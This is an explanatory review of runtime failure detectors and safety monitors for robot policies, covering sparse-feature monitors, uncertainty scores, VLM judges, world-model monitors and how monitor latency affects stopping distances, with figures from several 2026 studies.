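An alarm from any of these detectors is a single number, so it doesn't tell an engineer what went wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, present a method called MIND that tries to fix this. A single activation usually mixes many things, such as the position of the gripper and the next movement. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of learned directions *uᵢ*:

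*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *αᵢuᵢ*.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths *αᵢ*. The penalty pushes nearly all of them to zero, so only a few directions, called sparse features, are active at once.

Next, software looks for a fact that is true nearly every time a feature is active, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". The feature is named after that fact only if the fact is also true at least 90% of the time while the feature is active in new runs. The monitor tracks what fraction of the recent past each named feature was active and how often it switched on and off. It combines these measurements in a weighted sum, so an engineer can see which features contributed most to an alarm. For example, if the gripper closes short of a bowl, and the feature for closing is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the report describes the problem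 as closing too early.

Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor, which uses named features, with one that reads all the activations. They tested both on four simulated tasks with π0.5, moving and turning objects until 30% of attempts failed. The AUROC was 0.991 with named features and 0.988 with the full activations. The named-feature monitor detected 99% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the other detected 95% with a rate of 6%. The alarm typically came ten steps after the failure had begun with named features and 25 steps after with the full activations, so both monitors mostly detected failures already under way.

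On a real Franka arm that placed a pot and lid on a stove or stacked cups, the AUROC with named features was only 0.70 and 0.60 respectively. Neither result was clearly better than chance, nor were those of the monitor that read all the activations. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few examples of failure to learn from. The best of several variants detected 8 of the 11 stove failures with one false alarm. With the cups, it detected every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise. A probe that is very good at detecting the failures in its training data can therefore still miss other kinds.

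The explanations are also less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned each alarm into a short note, and for OpenVLA the note had the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. For now, an engineer could use such a note as a starting point for investigation, but it would be a weak basis for choosing an automatic response.

### Unusual runs that succeed and ordinary runs that fail

Feature distances and uncertainty scores measure how unusual a run is. An unusual run is stronger evidence of failure when the policy copes poorly with unusual conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) compared five detectors in conditions that the policy could handle only some of the time.

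One of the five was their own method, velocity-field disagreement. It fine-tunes two copies of a flow-matching policy on the same data in a different random order. At a given stage of generating an action, each copy computes a velocity, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. The detector adds up the squared differences between the two velocities,

*U* = Σ *s*/(1 − *s*) × |*v*₁ − *v*₂|² × Δ*s*,

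where *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (the finished action) and Δ*s* is the size of each step. Differences near the end count for more. The weight is 0.25 at *s* = 0.2 and 4 at *s* = 0.8.

The simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on ten long household tasks. In one set, moving the cameras cut the policy's success rate from 79% to 34%. The researchers had set every detector's threshold the same way, using successful runs with the cameras in their normal places.

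| Detector | Evidence | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | 100% | 22% |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar observations | 99% | 32% |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Two policy copies differ | 90% | 54% |
| Entropy of sampled actions | Scattered actions | 73% | 74% |
| STAC | Successive chunks differ | 72% | 63% |

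logpZO missed almost no failures, but it raised an alarm in 68% of the runs that succeeded. Per 100 runs with these cameras, that comes to about 65 genuine alarms and 23 false ones. An alarm therefore raised the probability of failure only from 66% to about 74%. To a large extent, the detector was reporting that someone had moved the cameras, which was true in every run. An alarm from the entropy score would have raised the probability to about 84%, but that score missed more than a quarter of the failures.

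The pattern was similar on a real Franka arm with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. The policy still succeeded in 85 of 152 runs. logpZO detected 90% of the failures but raised false alarms in about half of the successful runs. Velocity-field disagreement detected 60% of the failures and raised false alarms in 13% of the successful runs. The entropy score detected only 22% of the failures, and STAC detected 4%.

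The entropy score is one of the two signs that FIPER requires for an alarm, and it worked much better there, on policies trained for a single task. Römer and colleagues did not test the full FIPER rule on SmolVLA. With these thresholds, however, the full rule could have detected at most 22% of the real failures, because it misses every failure that the entropy score misses.

Failures in familiar conditions are even harder to detect. In a simulated task where the policy had to push a T-shaped object, conditions were the same as in training, but the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80% of runs. No detector caught more than 38% of these failures. Checking for unfamiliar conditions couldn't help much because there were none. Two copies of a policy trained on the same 50 demonstrations may also agree on a mistake, as Cao and Bansal's networks did.

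A policy can also fail without any sign of hesitation. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the robot stops, or ignores its instruction and smoothly does something else. In both cases, the policy's features can look ordinary and each action chunk can be consistent with the last. To catch a robot that fetches the wrong jar, a detector needs to compare the instruction with what the robot did. Partly for this reason, Sentinel includes a VLM that monitors the video. A probe might detect the mistake if its training runs included similar ones, but it has no general way to determine which jar was correct.

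The absence of an alarm from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a run is going well. An alarm is more informative, especially when the robot's actions have become erratic, but what it indicates depends on the surroundings.

### Why a detector fits only one policy

Methods that read activations are the most closely tied to a particular policy. The average and covariance matrix in a feature distance describe one network's features. Another policy's feature list may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one list has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. A probe's weights are also specific to one network. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek can extend to new tasks, but only if the same policy performs them.

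Features with similar names can also have different effects in different models. Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay active and measured how the robot arm moved. In OpenVLA, the arm moved in the direction given by the feature's name for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. In π0.5, a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move that way less often, in 6% of steps instead of 36%. The name was still a good guide to when the feature was active, but a prediction based on the OpenVLA results would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

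Methods that compare actions are easier to apply to a new policy, because a position in centimetres means the same thing for any arm. The formula in the worked example would run on any policy whose chunks overlap, though not on one that finishes each chunk before computing the next. But a good result with one policy or in one setting is evidently a poor guide to how well a method will detect failures in another. In VLA-FAIL's tests, STAC was the best of six methods for X-VLA in simulation but the worst on real robots. For π0.5, it was the worst in simulation and the second best on real robots.

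An outside auditor with only black-box access can't compute a feature distance or train a probe. The consistency score requires less access, but the auditor still needs both the commands the robot executed and the unused end of each chunk, which a developer might see no reason to save.

Further training changes the policy's features, so detectors that rely on them need to be recalibrated after every update. VLA-FAIL needs a pass over the training data, which took a little over an hour for one task. Collecting new successful runs to reset the thresholds takes longer. A probe may also need new examples of failure, and collecting those on a real robot means letting it fail.

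## Can a second model judge danger from the cameras?

A monitor can use a second model that works from camera images instead of reading the policy's activations. The second model can be a VLM that checks the images for signs of danger, or a world model that predicts the next images. With a world model, software can measure how far the real images differ from the predicted ones.

### What a VLM judge receives and returns

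To use a vision-language model (VLM) as a judge, software sends it frames from the video, the robot's instruction (such as "put the apple in the bowl"), and a question. The VLM usually writes some reasoning and ends with a yes or no that the software can act on. After the attempt, the software might send 32 frames spaced evenly over the whole recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. During the attempt, it instead sends a short window of recent frames, asks whether the robot is about to cause harm, and repeats this every second or two. Sentinel uses a VLM in a similar way to check progress.

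The choice of frames limits what the VLM can detect. Thirty-two frames from a one-minute recording are almost two seconds apart, so the apple can slip from the gripper between two frames. The VLM then has to infer the drop from where the apple ends up.

### Judging finished attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliably these judges assess an attempt after it ends. It collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots, and kept each source's outcome labels. Slightly more than half of the attempts failed. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while people staged the others or made them by editing recordings.

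The test covers task failures in completed recordings, so a judge that recognises an apple on the floor gets full marks even if it could not have warned that the apple was about to fall.

The team compared 13 detectors: six general-purpose VLMs, two VLMs trained for robot work, and five trained to detect failures. The table shows the balanced accuracy of eight of them. The last column covers one source, in which people steered a robot arm through assembly steps on a standard task board.

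| Detector | Type | Average over sources | Contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |

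Even the best judge was wrong about once in four attempts, and on assembly none scored above 0.60. The visible difference between a peg that is fully in its hole and one that has stopped just short may be only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the errors and concluded that the judges usually detect when the robot moves the wrong object but often miss a grasp that slips or a gripper that closes on nothing. They followed no fixed protocol, so this is only an impression, but it fits the results of Qiao and colleagues, whose detector improved most on wiping once it had force readings. Four of the FailBench sources also recorded force or sound, but the judges received only images and text.

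### A bias towards success

When the images were ambiguous, the judges tended to report success. In one recording, the robot drops the apple on the way to the bowl, which stays empty, but Gemma wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible there. In another, the gripper appeared to hold some grapes from one camera angle, while two other views showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and still answered that the robot had succeeded. After a failed stacking attempt, Gemma ended its reasoning with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

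These examples come from a single model, but one of the 14 sources, a set of 30 kitchen recordings that all end in failure, provides a rough check on other models. Gemini 3 Flash detected 40% of the failures, GPT-4o 53%, and Gemma 73%. A robot that relied on such a judge to decide when to retry would often not retry a failed task.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. The team takes this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't correct the bias. But hard cases could equally cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so a test that varied the amount of reasoning would be more convincing.

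### Why specialised detectors did worse

Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and reported failure almost every time. On recordings from its developers' own published dataset, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a larger set, but 79.7% of the attempts in that set were failures, so a program that always reported failure would have scored 79.7%.

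Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each specialised detector with the general model it was trained from. All five detectors scored lower, though for two of them the difference was negligible. Guardian, for example, scored 0.627 against 0.629. But Guardian's average included two sources released by its own developers, on which it clearly beat its starting model. Without those two, it scored 0.596 and the general model 0.639. The extra training seems to have taught these detectors what failure looks like in one laboratory's recordings and made them somewhat worse on others.

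Showing the judge less of the scene helped slightly. A VLM first receives four frames and the instruction, then draws a rectangle around the area that should determine the outcome. The judge sees only that area from each fixed camera. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but introduced 160 new errors. On assembly, balanced accuracy rose only to 0.591, from 0.567. When Gemma was the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, which suggests that the benefit comes from removing distractions.

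### Catching danger before it is too late

A safety monitor has to recognise danger early enough for someone or something to intervene. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 438 short videos in which a household robot does something dangerous. The hazards came from a language model and from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. Google's video generator Veo 3.1 made many of the videos, and the rest came from a simulator. People discarded generated videos that broke basic laws of physics, but none of the footage shows a real robot, so results on real cameras could be better or worse.

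Annotators marked when the robot first visibly moved towards danger, when harm became highly probable (the point of no return), and when the harm occurred. The intervention deadline is 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. In one video, a robot lowers frozen food into hot oil. The movement towards danger becomes visible at 3.6 seconds and the point of no return is at 4.0 seconds, so a warning is fully on time only between 3.6 and 3.8 seconds.

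That window is narrower than the uncertainty in the labels. Two annotators working separately placed the point of no return 0.80 seconds apart on average, and the start of the dangerous movement 1.09 seconds apart. The team relabelled 238 videos to settle disagreements, but the agreed times may still be off by more than a fifth of a second.

Each VLM received overlapping two-second windows of 20 frames, with the time printed on every frame, and answered either "Safe" or the time at which the danger began. The VLM receives the whole window before it answers, so that time can be up to two seconds in the past. The table therefore shows how well the VLMs locate danger in a video, and a robot would have received the warnings later than the reported times. The last row is the team's own monitor, HD-Guard, which processes frames as they arrive.

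| Monitor | Too early | On time | Late, but before the harm | After the harm or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 7.3% | 26.5% | 55.5% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 93.6% of the videos, but in two thirds of all the videos its warning came before the robot had begun to do anything dangerous. Qwen3-VL-4B rarely warned too early, but in more than half of the videos it gave no warning before the harm occurred.

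Every video in the test contains a hazard, so the early warnings that Pu and colleagues describe as false alarms are a poor substitute for a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm on the first frame of every video would have a perfect detection rate. It is unknown how often any of these monitors would stop a robot that was washing dishes safely.

### A fast model and a slow one

HD-Guard divides the work between two VLMs. The fast one, MiniCPM-o 4.5, has nine billion parameters and gives each frame a colour.

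| Colour | What the fast model looks for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The robot is still, or nothing is in its path | The fast model checks one frame a second |
| Yellow | The robot is within 50 cm of something, moving towards it, holding an object or near a hazard such as a stove | The fast model checks five frames a second, and the slow model examines the scene |
| Red | A collision is happening or less than half a second away, or there is fire, smoke or a spill | The robot stops at once |

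The slow model, Qwen3-VL-30B, receives the current frame and the two before it. It is prompted to identify the objects, work out how the robot is moving, and apply safety rules (for example, heating a sealed container in a microwave is dangerous). It then outputs "danger" or "safe". Meanwhile, the fast model keeps checking new frames. The robot stops as soon as the fast model returns red or the slow model returns "danger", so the fast model can stop the robot without waiting for the slow one.

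This worked well when a robot rolled towards a chair. The fast model returned yellow from 1.0 seconds and red at 2.1, before the point of no return at 4.4. In another video, a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 classified every window as safe and described the robot's handling of the container as gentle. HD-Guard's slow model detected the danger, but it took 4.78 seconds to respond, so its answer came at 5.78, almost two seconds after the point of no return. Pu and colleagues point out that this kind of hazard often develops slowly, so a late stop might still have prevented an accident.

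In the frozen food case, HD-Guard stopped the robot at 4.12 seconds, just after the point of no return. Ice crystals had fallen from the food earlier, but the slow model received only the latest frames. In the published trace, it was right to stop the robot but gave the wrong reason, that the robot might be about to move a hot pot.

In a fourth case, the two models disagreed. A robot watering a plant began to spill water towards a radio, and the fast model returned red at 2.33 seconds, 0.27 seconds before the water reached the radio. The slow model took 7.11 seconds and classified the scene as safe. The system acted on the fast model's answer, but further delays kept the robot from stopping until 3.89 seconds.

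HD-Guard raised an alarm in 86.5% of the videos, but in roughly 19% of all videos the alarm came after the harm. It scored 24.9 on a scale where 100 means every warning was on time, compared with 17.8 for its fast model alone and 28.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. Adding the slow model improved the score mainly by cutting the share of warnings that came too early from 45.0% to 24.9%.

HD-Guard's average delay was 3.10 seconds, about the same as the fast model's alone. Pu and colleagues suggest that HD-Guard's tendency to react early, by 2.39 seconds on average, makes up for the delay. But a warning that comes too early in one video doesn't make up for a late one in another.

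### Early warnings from real recordings

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of recordings of real mobile robots, with 25 recordings and 34,912 frames in total. The first set showed a robot moving among people indoors, the second showed a TIAGo robot from PAL Robotics avoiding indoor obstacles, and the third showed a robot in outdoor crowds.

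The team labelled each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. Outdoors, for example, a distance under 0.5 metres was unsafe, and one between 0.5 and 1.2 metres was potentially unsafe. Only 4% of all frames were unsafe.

Three open VLMs with seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) then had to assign the same labels. Each received between 2 and 32 recent images, either alone or with the robot's speed and laser distance readings. This made 96 combinations of model, input and number of images.

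Qwen with 28 images reached the highest accuracy, 73.4%, barely above the 71.6% that a program would have scored by always answering "safe". No combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, even when the VLM was given the distance to the nearest obstacle. The prompt deliberately left out the distances that defined each label. Still, a VLM looks like the wrong tool for detecting plain proximity. A simple threshold on the laser scanner would have labelled the TIAGo recordings perfectly, since the labels came from that scanner.

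Farooq and colleagues then checked whether the VLMs had at least answered "potentially unsafe" before things became unsafe. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. A warning was usable if it left enough time to stop but did not come much earlier than that. The time needed is

*T* = *reaction time* + *speed*/*braking deceleration* + *safety margin*.

A robot moving at one metre per second and braking at one metre per second squared needs one second to stop. Adding half a second each for reaction and margin makes *T* two seconds. The most generous of the study's five definitions allows a warning up to five seconds earlier than necessary, so a usable warning here would come between seven and two seconds before the event.

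| Model and input | Usable | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensor data | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

The best combinations gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but none of the 24 combinations in this part of the study gave a usable warning before more than 19 of them. Under the strictest definition, which allowed only one extra second, the maximum was nine.

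A VLM that answered "potentially unsafe" for every frame would have warned of nearly every event, so the number of events that had some warning, in which Farooq and colleagues see promise, is less impressive than it looks. The study doesn't report how many warnings came when no event followed, but its other figures can be used to calculate a minimum rate of unnecessary caution. InternVL with six images labelled only 54.3% of all frames correctly, so even if it got every potentially unsafe and unsafe frame wrong, it must also have mislabelled at least 24% of the safe ones.

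An early warning can also be correct and still not help. About half of the outdoor frames really were potentially unsafe, because people were close by most of the time. A robot that braked for every such frame would never get through the crowd.

The models in this study were small, and larger or newer ones may do better. The team also tested them only on recordings, so no warning changed what a robot did.

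### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

A monitor can also learn what normally follows each action and measure how far the camera images depart from it. This requires no description of what might go wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used in laboratories. It monitored two tasks in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two on the real robot, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube.

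The monitor, called FoMo-FD, first compresses each camera image into a latent state. Its world model receives four successive latent states and the next four commands to the robot. From successful demonstrations, it learns a flow that turns random noise into the latent states that normally follow those commands. During operation, after the robot has carried out the four commands, the monitor runs the flow backwards to turn the observed latent state into noise. Abnormal outcomes end up farther from the centre of the noise distribution than ordinary ones, so the monitor uses the squared distance from the centre as its score. The logpZO method works similarly, but it scores each observation without using the commands that led to it.

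Running the flow backwards takes into account how much normal outcomes vary. Suppose the needle normally moves ten millimetres after a certain command, and this time it moves 13. With one number and normally distributed outcomes, the score is

*r* = ((*observed* − *average*)/*standard deviation*)².

Suppose a prediction is off by three millimetres. If the usual movement varies by one millimetre, *r* = (3/1)² = 9, which is suspicious, but if it varies by five millimetres, *r* = (3/5)² = 0.36, which is ordinary. The plain prediction error would be the same in both cases.

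Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful runs per task and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. If a new successful run is like those 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them and causing a false alarm.

The test included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Each cell shows the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate.

| Method | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
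|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 46.2% / 0.0% | 95.6% / 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the commands | 46.9% / 2.5% | 83.4% / 3.8% |
| Same world model, plain prediction error | 23.4% / 1.2% | 19.7% / 7.5% |
| logpZO | 47.2% / 2.5% | 61.9% / 2.5% |
| VLM judge | 20.3% / 12.5% | 17.8% / 16.2% |

This is a very good result with the wrist camera, and the large gap between the first and third rows shows that performance depends heavily on how the mismatch is measured. The VLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, received one frame per second and a description of the possible failures, but detected fewer than a quarter of them.

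The 2.5% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it represents only two of 80 runs, and the true rate could be nearly 9%. The team also deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or blurring the image with virtual blood. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of these failures and 87.8% of those that arose naturally. The alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so it would more often limit the damage from a dropped needle than prevent the drop.

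### Classifying the predictions

A world model's predictions can also serve as input to a trained detector. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for long tasks, where the meaning of an image depends on the stage of the task. A cup on the table is normal before the robot picks it up and a bad sign after the robot should have lifted it. A world model predicts the latent state that should follow from the recent images and the proposed action chunk. A second network takes the predictions so far and estimates the probability that the task will fail. The system never compares a prediction with what happened next, and unlike FoMo-FD it needs failed runs for training.

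The longest test used simulated household tasks that took more than 8,000 steps on average. Foresight's balanced accuracy was 0.78, while SAFE, which reads the policy's activations, scored 0.64. The AUROC gap was much smaller, at 0.76 to 0.72. Balanced accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, and Zhang and colleagues report each method at the setting that worked best for it, so the AUROC comparison is probably fairer. They also acknowledge that the world model needs so much computation that it is hard to run on the robot.

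### What working from the outside costs

An auditor could run any of these monitors with black-box access, because none of them reads a policy's activations. The VLM judges need only video and the instruction. FoMo-FD also uses the commands sent to the robot, though it still detected 83.4% of failures without them. Foresight needs each action chunk before the robot carries it out.

A monitor that needs no access to a policy may still work badly on a policy it wasn't trained with. On a real arm, a Foresight detector trained on runs of π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs of ACT, a simpler policy. A detector trained on ACT scored 0.56 on π0.5, little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes. If it misses the toy lion, which it should pick up first, it may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. ACT tends to fail after such a miss,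 so a detector trained on ACT may treat the start of a recovery as a failure.

The position of the camera matters even more. When the surgical robot had a poor grip on the ring, FoMo-FD detected all 20 failures with the wrist camera and none with the fixed one. Adding the second view to a good one raised overall detection only from 95.6% to 96.2%. Someone buying a robot could probably gain more from moving a camera than from choosing a better model.

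FoMo-FD can detect a view that suddenly becomes worse. It raised an alarm in all 40 runs with virtual blood on the lens, whichever camera it used. It is much less likely to react to a view that was always incomplete. If a cupboard hid the same corner of the kitchen in every training run, the view looks normal even when a child is standing in that corner.

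## How fast must a monitor be?

Li and colleagues point out that a safety check can make a correct decision useless by delaying it. HD-Guard, which pairs a fast VLM with a slow one, took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second covers 3.7 metres in that time. Whether this is too slow depends on the distance to the hazard and on what the robot does while the monitor works.

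### Where the time goes

The delay between the appearance of a hazard and the end of the robot's movement has five parts.

| Part | What takes the time | What a monitor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | At 30 images a second, up to 33 milliseconds pass before a camera captures the hazard | Nothing, unless it waits to collect several images |
| Computation | A model processes the images | Its own processing time |
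| Network | Data travel to a remote computer and back, and may queue there | The whole trip, if the monitor runs remotely |
| Decision | Software turns a score into a command to stop | Any wait for a sustained signal or a second model |
| Braking | The motors bring the robot to rest | Nothing |

The time a monitor takes to reach a decision is easy to overlook. In the worked example of disagreeing action chunks, the smoothed score passed its threshold 1.5 seconds after the first disagreement, although such a score takes only milliseconds to compute.

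A monitor that must approve every action chunk delays all of the robot's movements, including the safe ones. Running the monitor alongside the policy avoids this delay, but the robot is already carrying out the action by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

Published response times can leave out part of the delay. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors for a driving policy that produces ten plans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per plan. For monitors that use a model as a judge, the reported time runs from sending the query until the answer is complete, including network transfer and queueing if another company hosts the model. It excludes gathering the evidence and writing the prompt, so the full delay in a car would be somewhat longer.

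A safety function must also be fast enough in the worst case, not just on average. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers must use worst-case execution times when they convert reaction times into safe distances. A hosted model has no guaranteed worst-case time because the connection can slow down or fail.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

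Or gives a simple formula for the distance that a robot needs:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* is the delay before braking begins, *a* is the braking deceleration and *m* is a safety margin. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres of clear floor. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can confirm only 0.8 metres, it is going too fast. Slowing to 1.04 metres per second would be enough.

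Suppose the robot brakes only after a VLM judge has returned its verdict, which takes another two seconds. The distance becomes 2.70 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 3.35 metres. The delay accounts for four fifths of this, and even doubling the deceleration would save less than 25 centimetres. To stop within 0.95 metres while still waiting for the judge, the robot would have to slow to 0.32 metres per second.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay that a robot can afford when an obstacle appears at distance *D*:

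*τ* = (*D* − *m*)/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

For the warehouse robot, this is 1.1 seconds if the obstacle is two metres away and 0.3 seconds if it is one metre away.

### When a person is moving too

The stopping formula assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. Industrial robot standards have a method for people who approach, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must slow down or stop whenever a person comes closer than a protective separation distance, which depends on both of their speeds. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* writes this distance in a form that amounts to

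*S* = (*r* + *p*) × *T* + (*r*/2 + *p*) × *B* + *C* + *Z*,

where *r* is the robot's speed towards the person and *p* is the person's speed towards the robot. *T* is the time for sensing and control, and *B* is the braking time. The robot's speed counts only half during braking because it falls steadily to zero, while the person may keep coming at full speed. *C* allows for a hand that gets some way into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and *Z* covers errors in both measured positions.

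*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a small arm. The person moves at 0.8 metres per second and the arm at 0.3, with 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to brake. *C* is 0.08 metres and *Z* totals 0.04 metres. The required separation is therefore 0.35 metres. A judge that added two seconds to the reaction time would raise it to 2.55 metres, which would prevent the person and the arm from working at the same bench.

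The assumed speed of the person matters a lot. The study used 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. These values come from ISO 13855, a standard for placing protective devices such as light curtains. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, each extra second of delay adds 1.9 metres to the small arm's separation distance.

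A robot can start slowing before that limit. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner covers a protective field and a wider warning field around it. As a person approaches, the arm's speed falls linearly from its normal value at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. If those edges lie at 1.5 and 0.5 metres, the arm moves at half speed when a person is one metre away.

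Engineers can also build the delay into a control barrier function. The simple version, *h* = *d* − 0.5, uses only the current distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead uses the smallest distance predicted during the stopping manoeuvre, in which the robot keeps its speed for the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate.

These calculations need a reliable braking time, which a humanoid may not have. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and that the robot may be walking towards the light curtain. The study therefore uses the worst stopping time measured and does not claim a certified distance.

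*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, the specification that contained the separation formula. The new edition's part for robot makers excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public. This standard may therefore not require the maker of a household robot to apply the formula, even though that robot also needs time to stop.

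### A city that doesn't wait

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated city that keeps running while a model computes its response. The city has 36 routes on five maps, with pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signals and hazards such as oil on the pavement. A harder setting puts more people and vehicles on the same routes.

Eight VLMs each controlled a delivery agent. At every step, the VLM received the view ahead, recent frames and directions to the next point on the route. It chose one of 16 actions: moving one, two or four metres, turning, or waiting for up to three seconds. In one mode the city froze until the VLM answered, and in the other it kept moving. The table shows the averages for the hardest setting, with 288 episodes per mode.

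| | City paused | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Agent reached it with no collision, hazard contact or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the VLM was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the agent was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

With the delay, collisions rose twelvefold, a harm that can't be seen from arrivals alone. Of these collisions, 84% happened while the VLM was still deciding. Collisions during actions also nearly doubled, which fits the idea that an action chosen from an old image suits the new scene less well.

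The paused test was also a poor guide to which agent would be safest in real time. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused city, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in real time. Grok 4.6, which took 38 seconds per decision, went from 2.7 collisions per episode in the paused city to 78.4 in real time. Inkling was almost as slow but had only 36.6 in real time, probably because it made longer moves and so needed fewer decisions. Across all three settings, average response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93% of the differences in collisions between models. This pattern is rough because it comes from only eight models, and the response times include delays from the services the team used to access them.

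The number of injuries in a real street would be much lower than the collision count suggests. Prolonged contact with one pedestrian can count several times, so 40 collisions need not mean 40 people. The pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas real people would often step around a robot that was standing still. The instructions differed between the modes too, because in real-time mode the VLM was told that the city kept moving and was encouraged to make shorter moves. But none of this seems likely to explain a twelvefold increase in collisions.

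When Xu and colleagues raised each model's reasoning effort from its default to the highest level tested, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. No agent completed a route safely. The actions themselves were slightly better, with collisions during movement falling from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 19 centimetres of progress per decision, but its response time grew from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

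But an agent can learn to cope with a delay. The team trained a small VLM with four billion parameters on recorded runs, with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision. On two maps it had not seen in training, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model without this training.

RT-SAFE measures the acting agent's delay, and none of its agents had a separate monitor. The results still matter for a monitor that must answer before each action, because its delay adds to the agent's own. Agents made about 60 decisions per episode in the hardest setting, so a monitor that took five seconds per decision would add five minutes of standing in traffic. Each approval would also be based on a scene at least five seconds old. A more careful monitor could prevent a few collisions during movement but cause more collisions than that by making the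 agent wait.

### Buying time for a slow model

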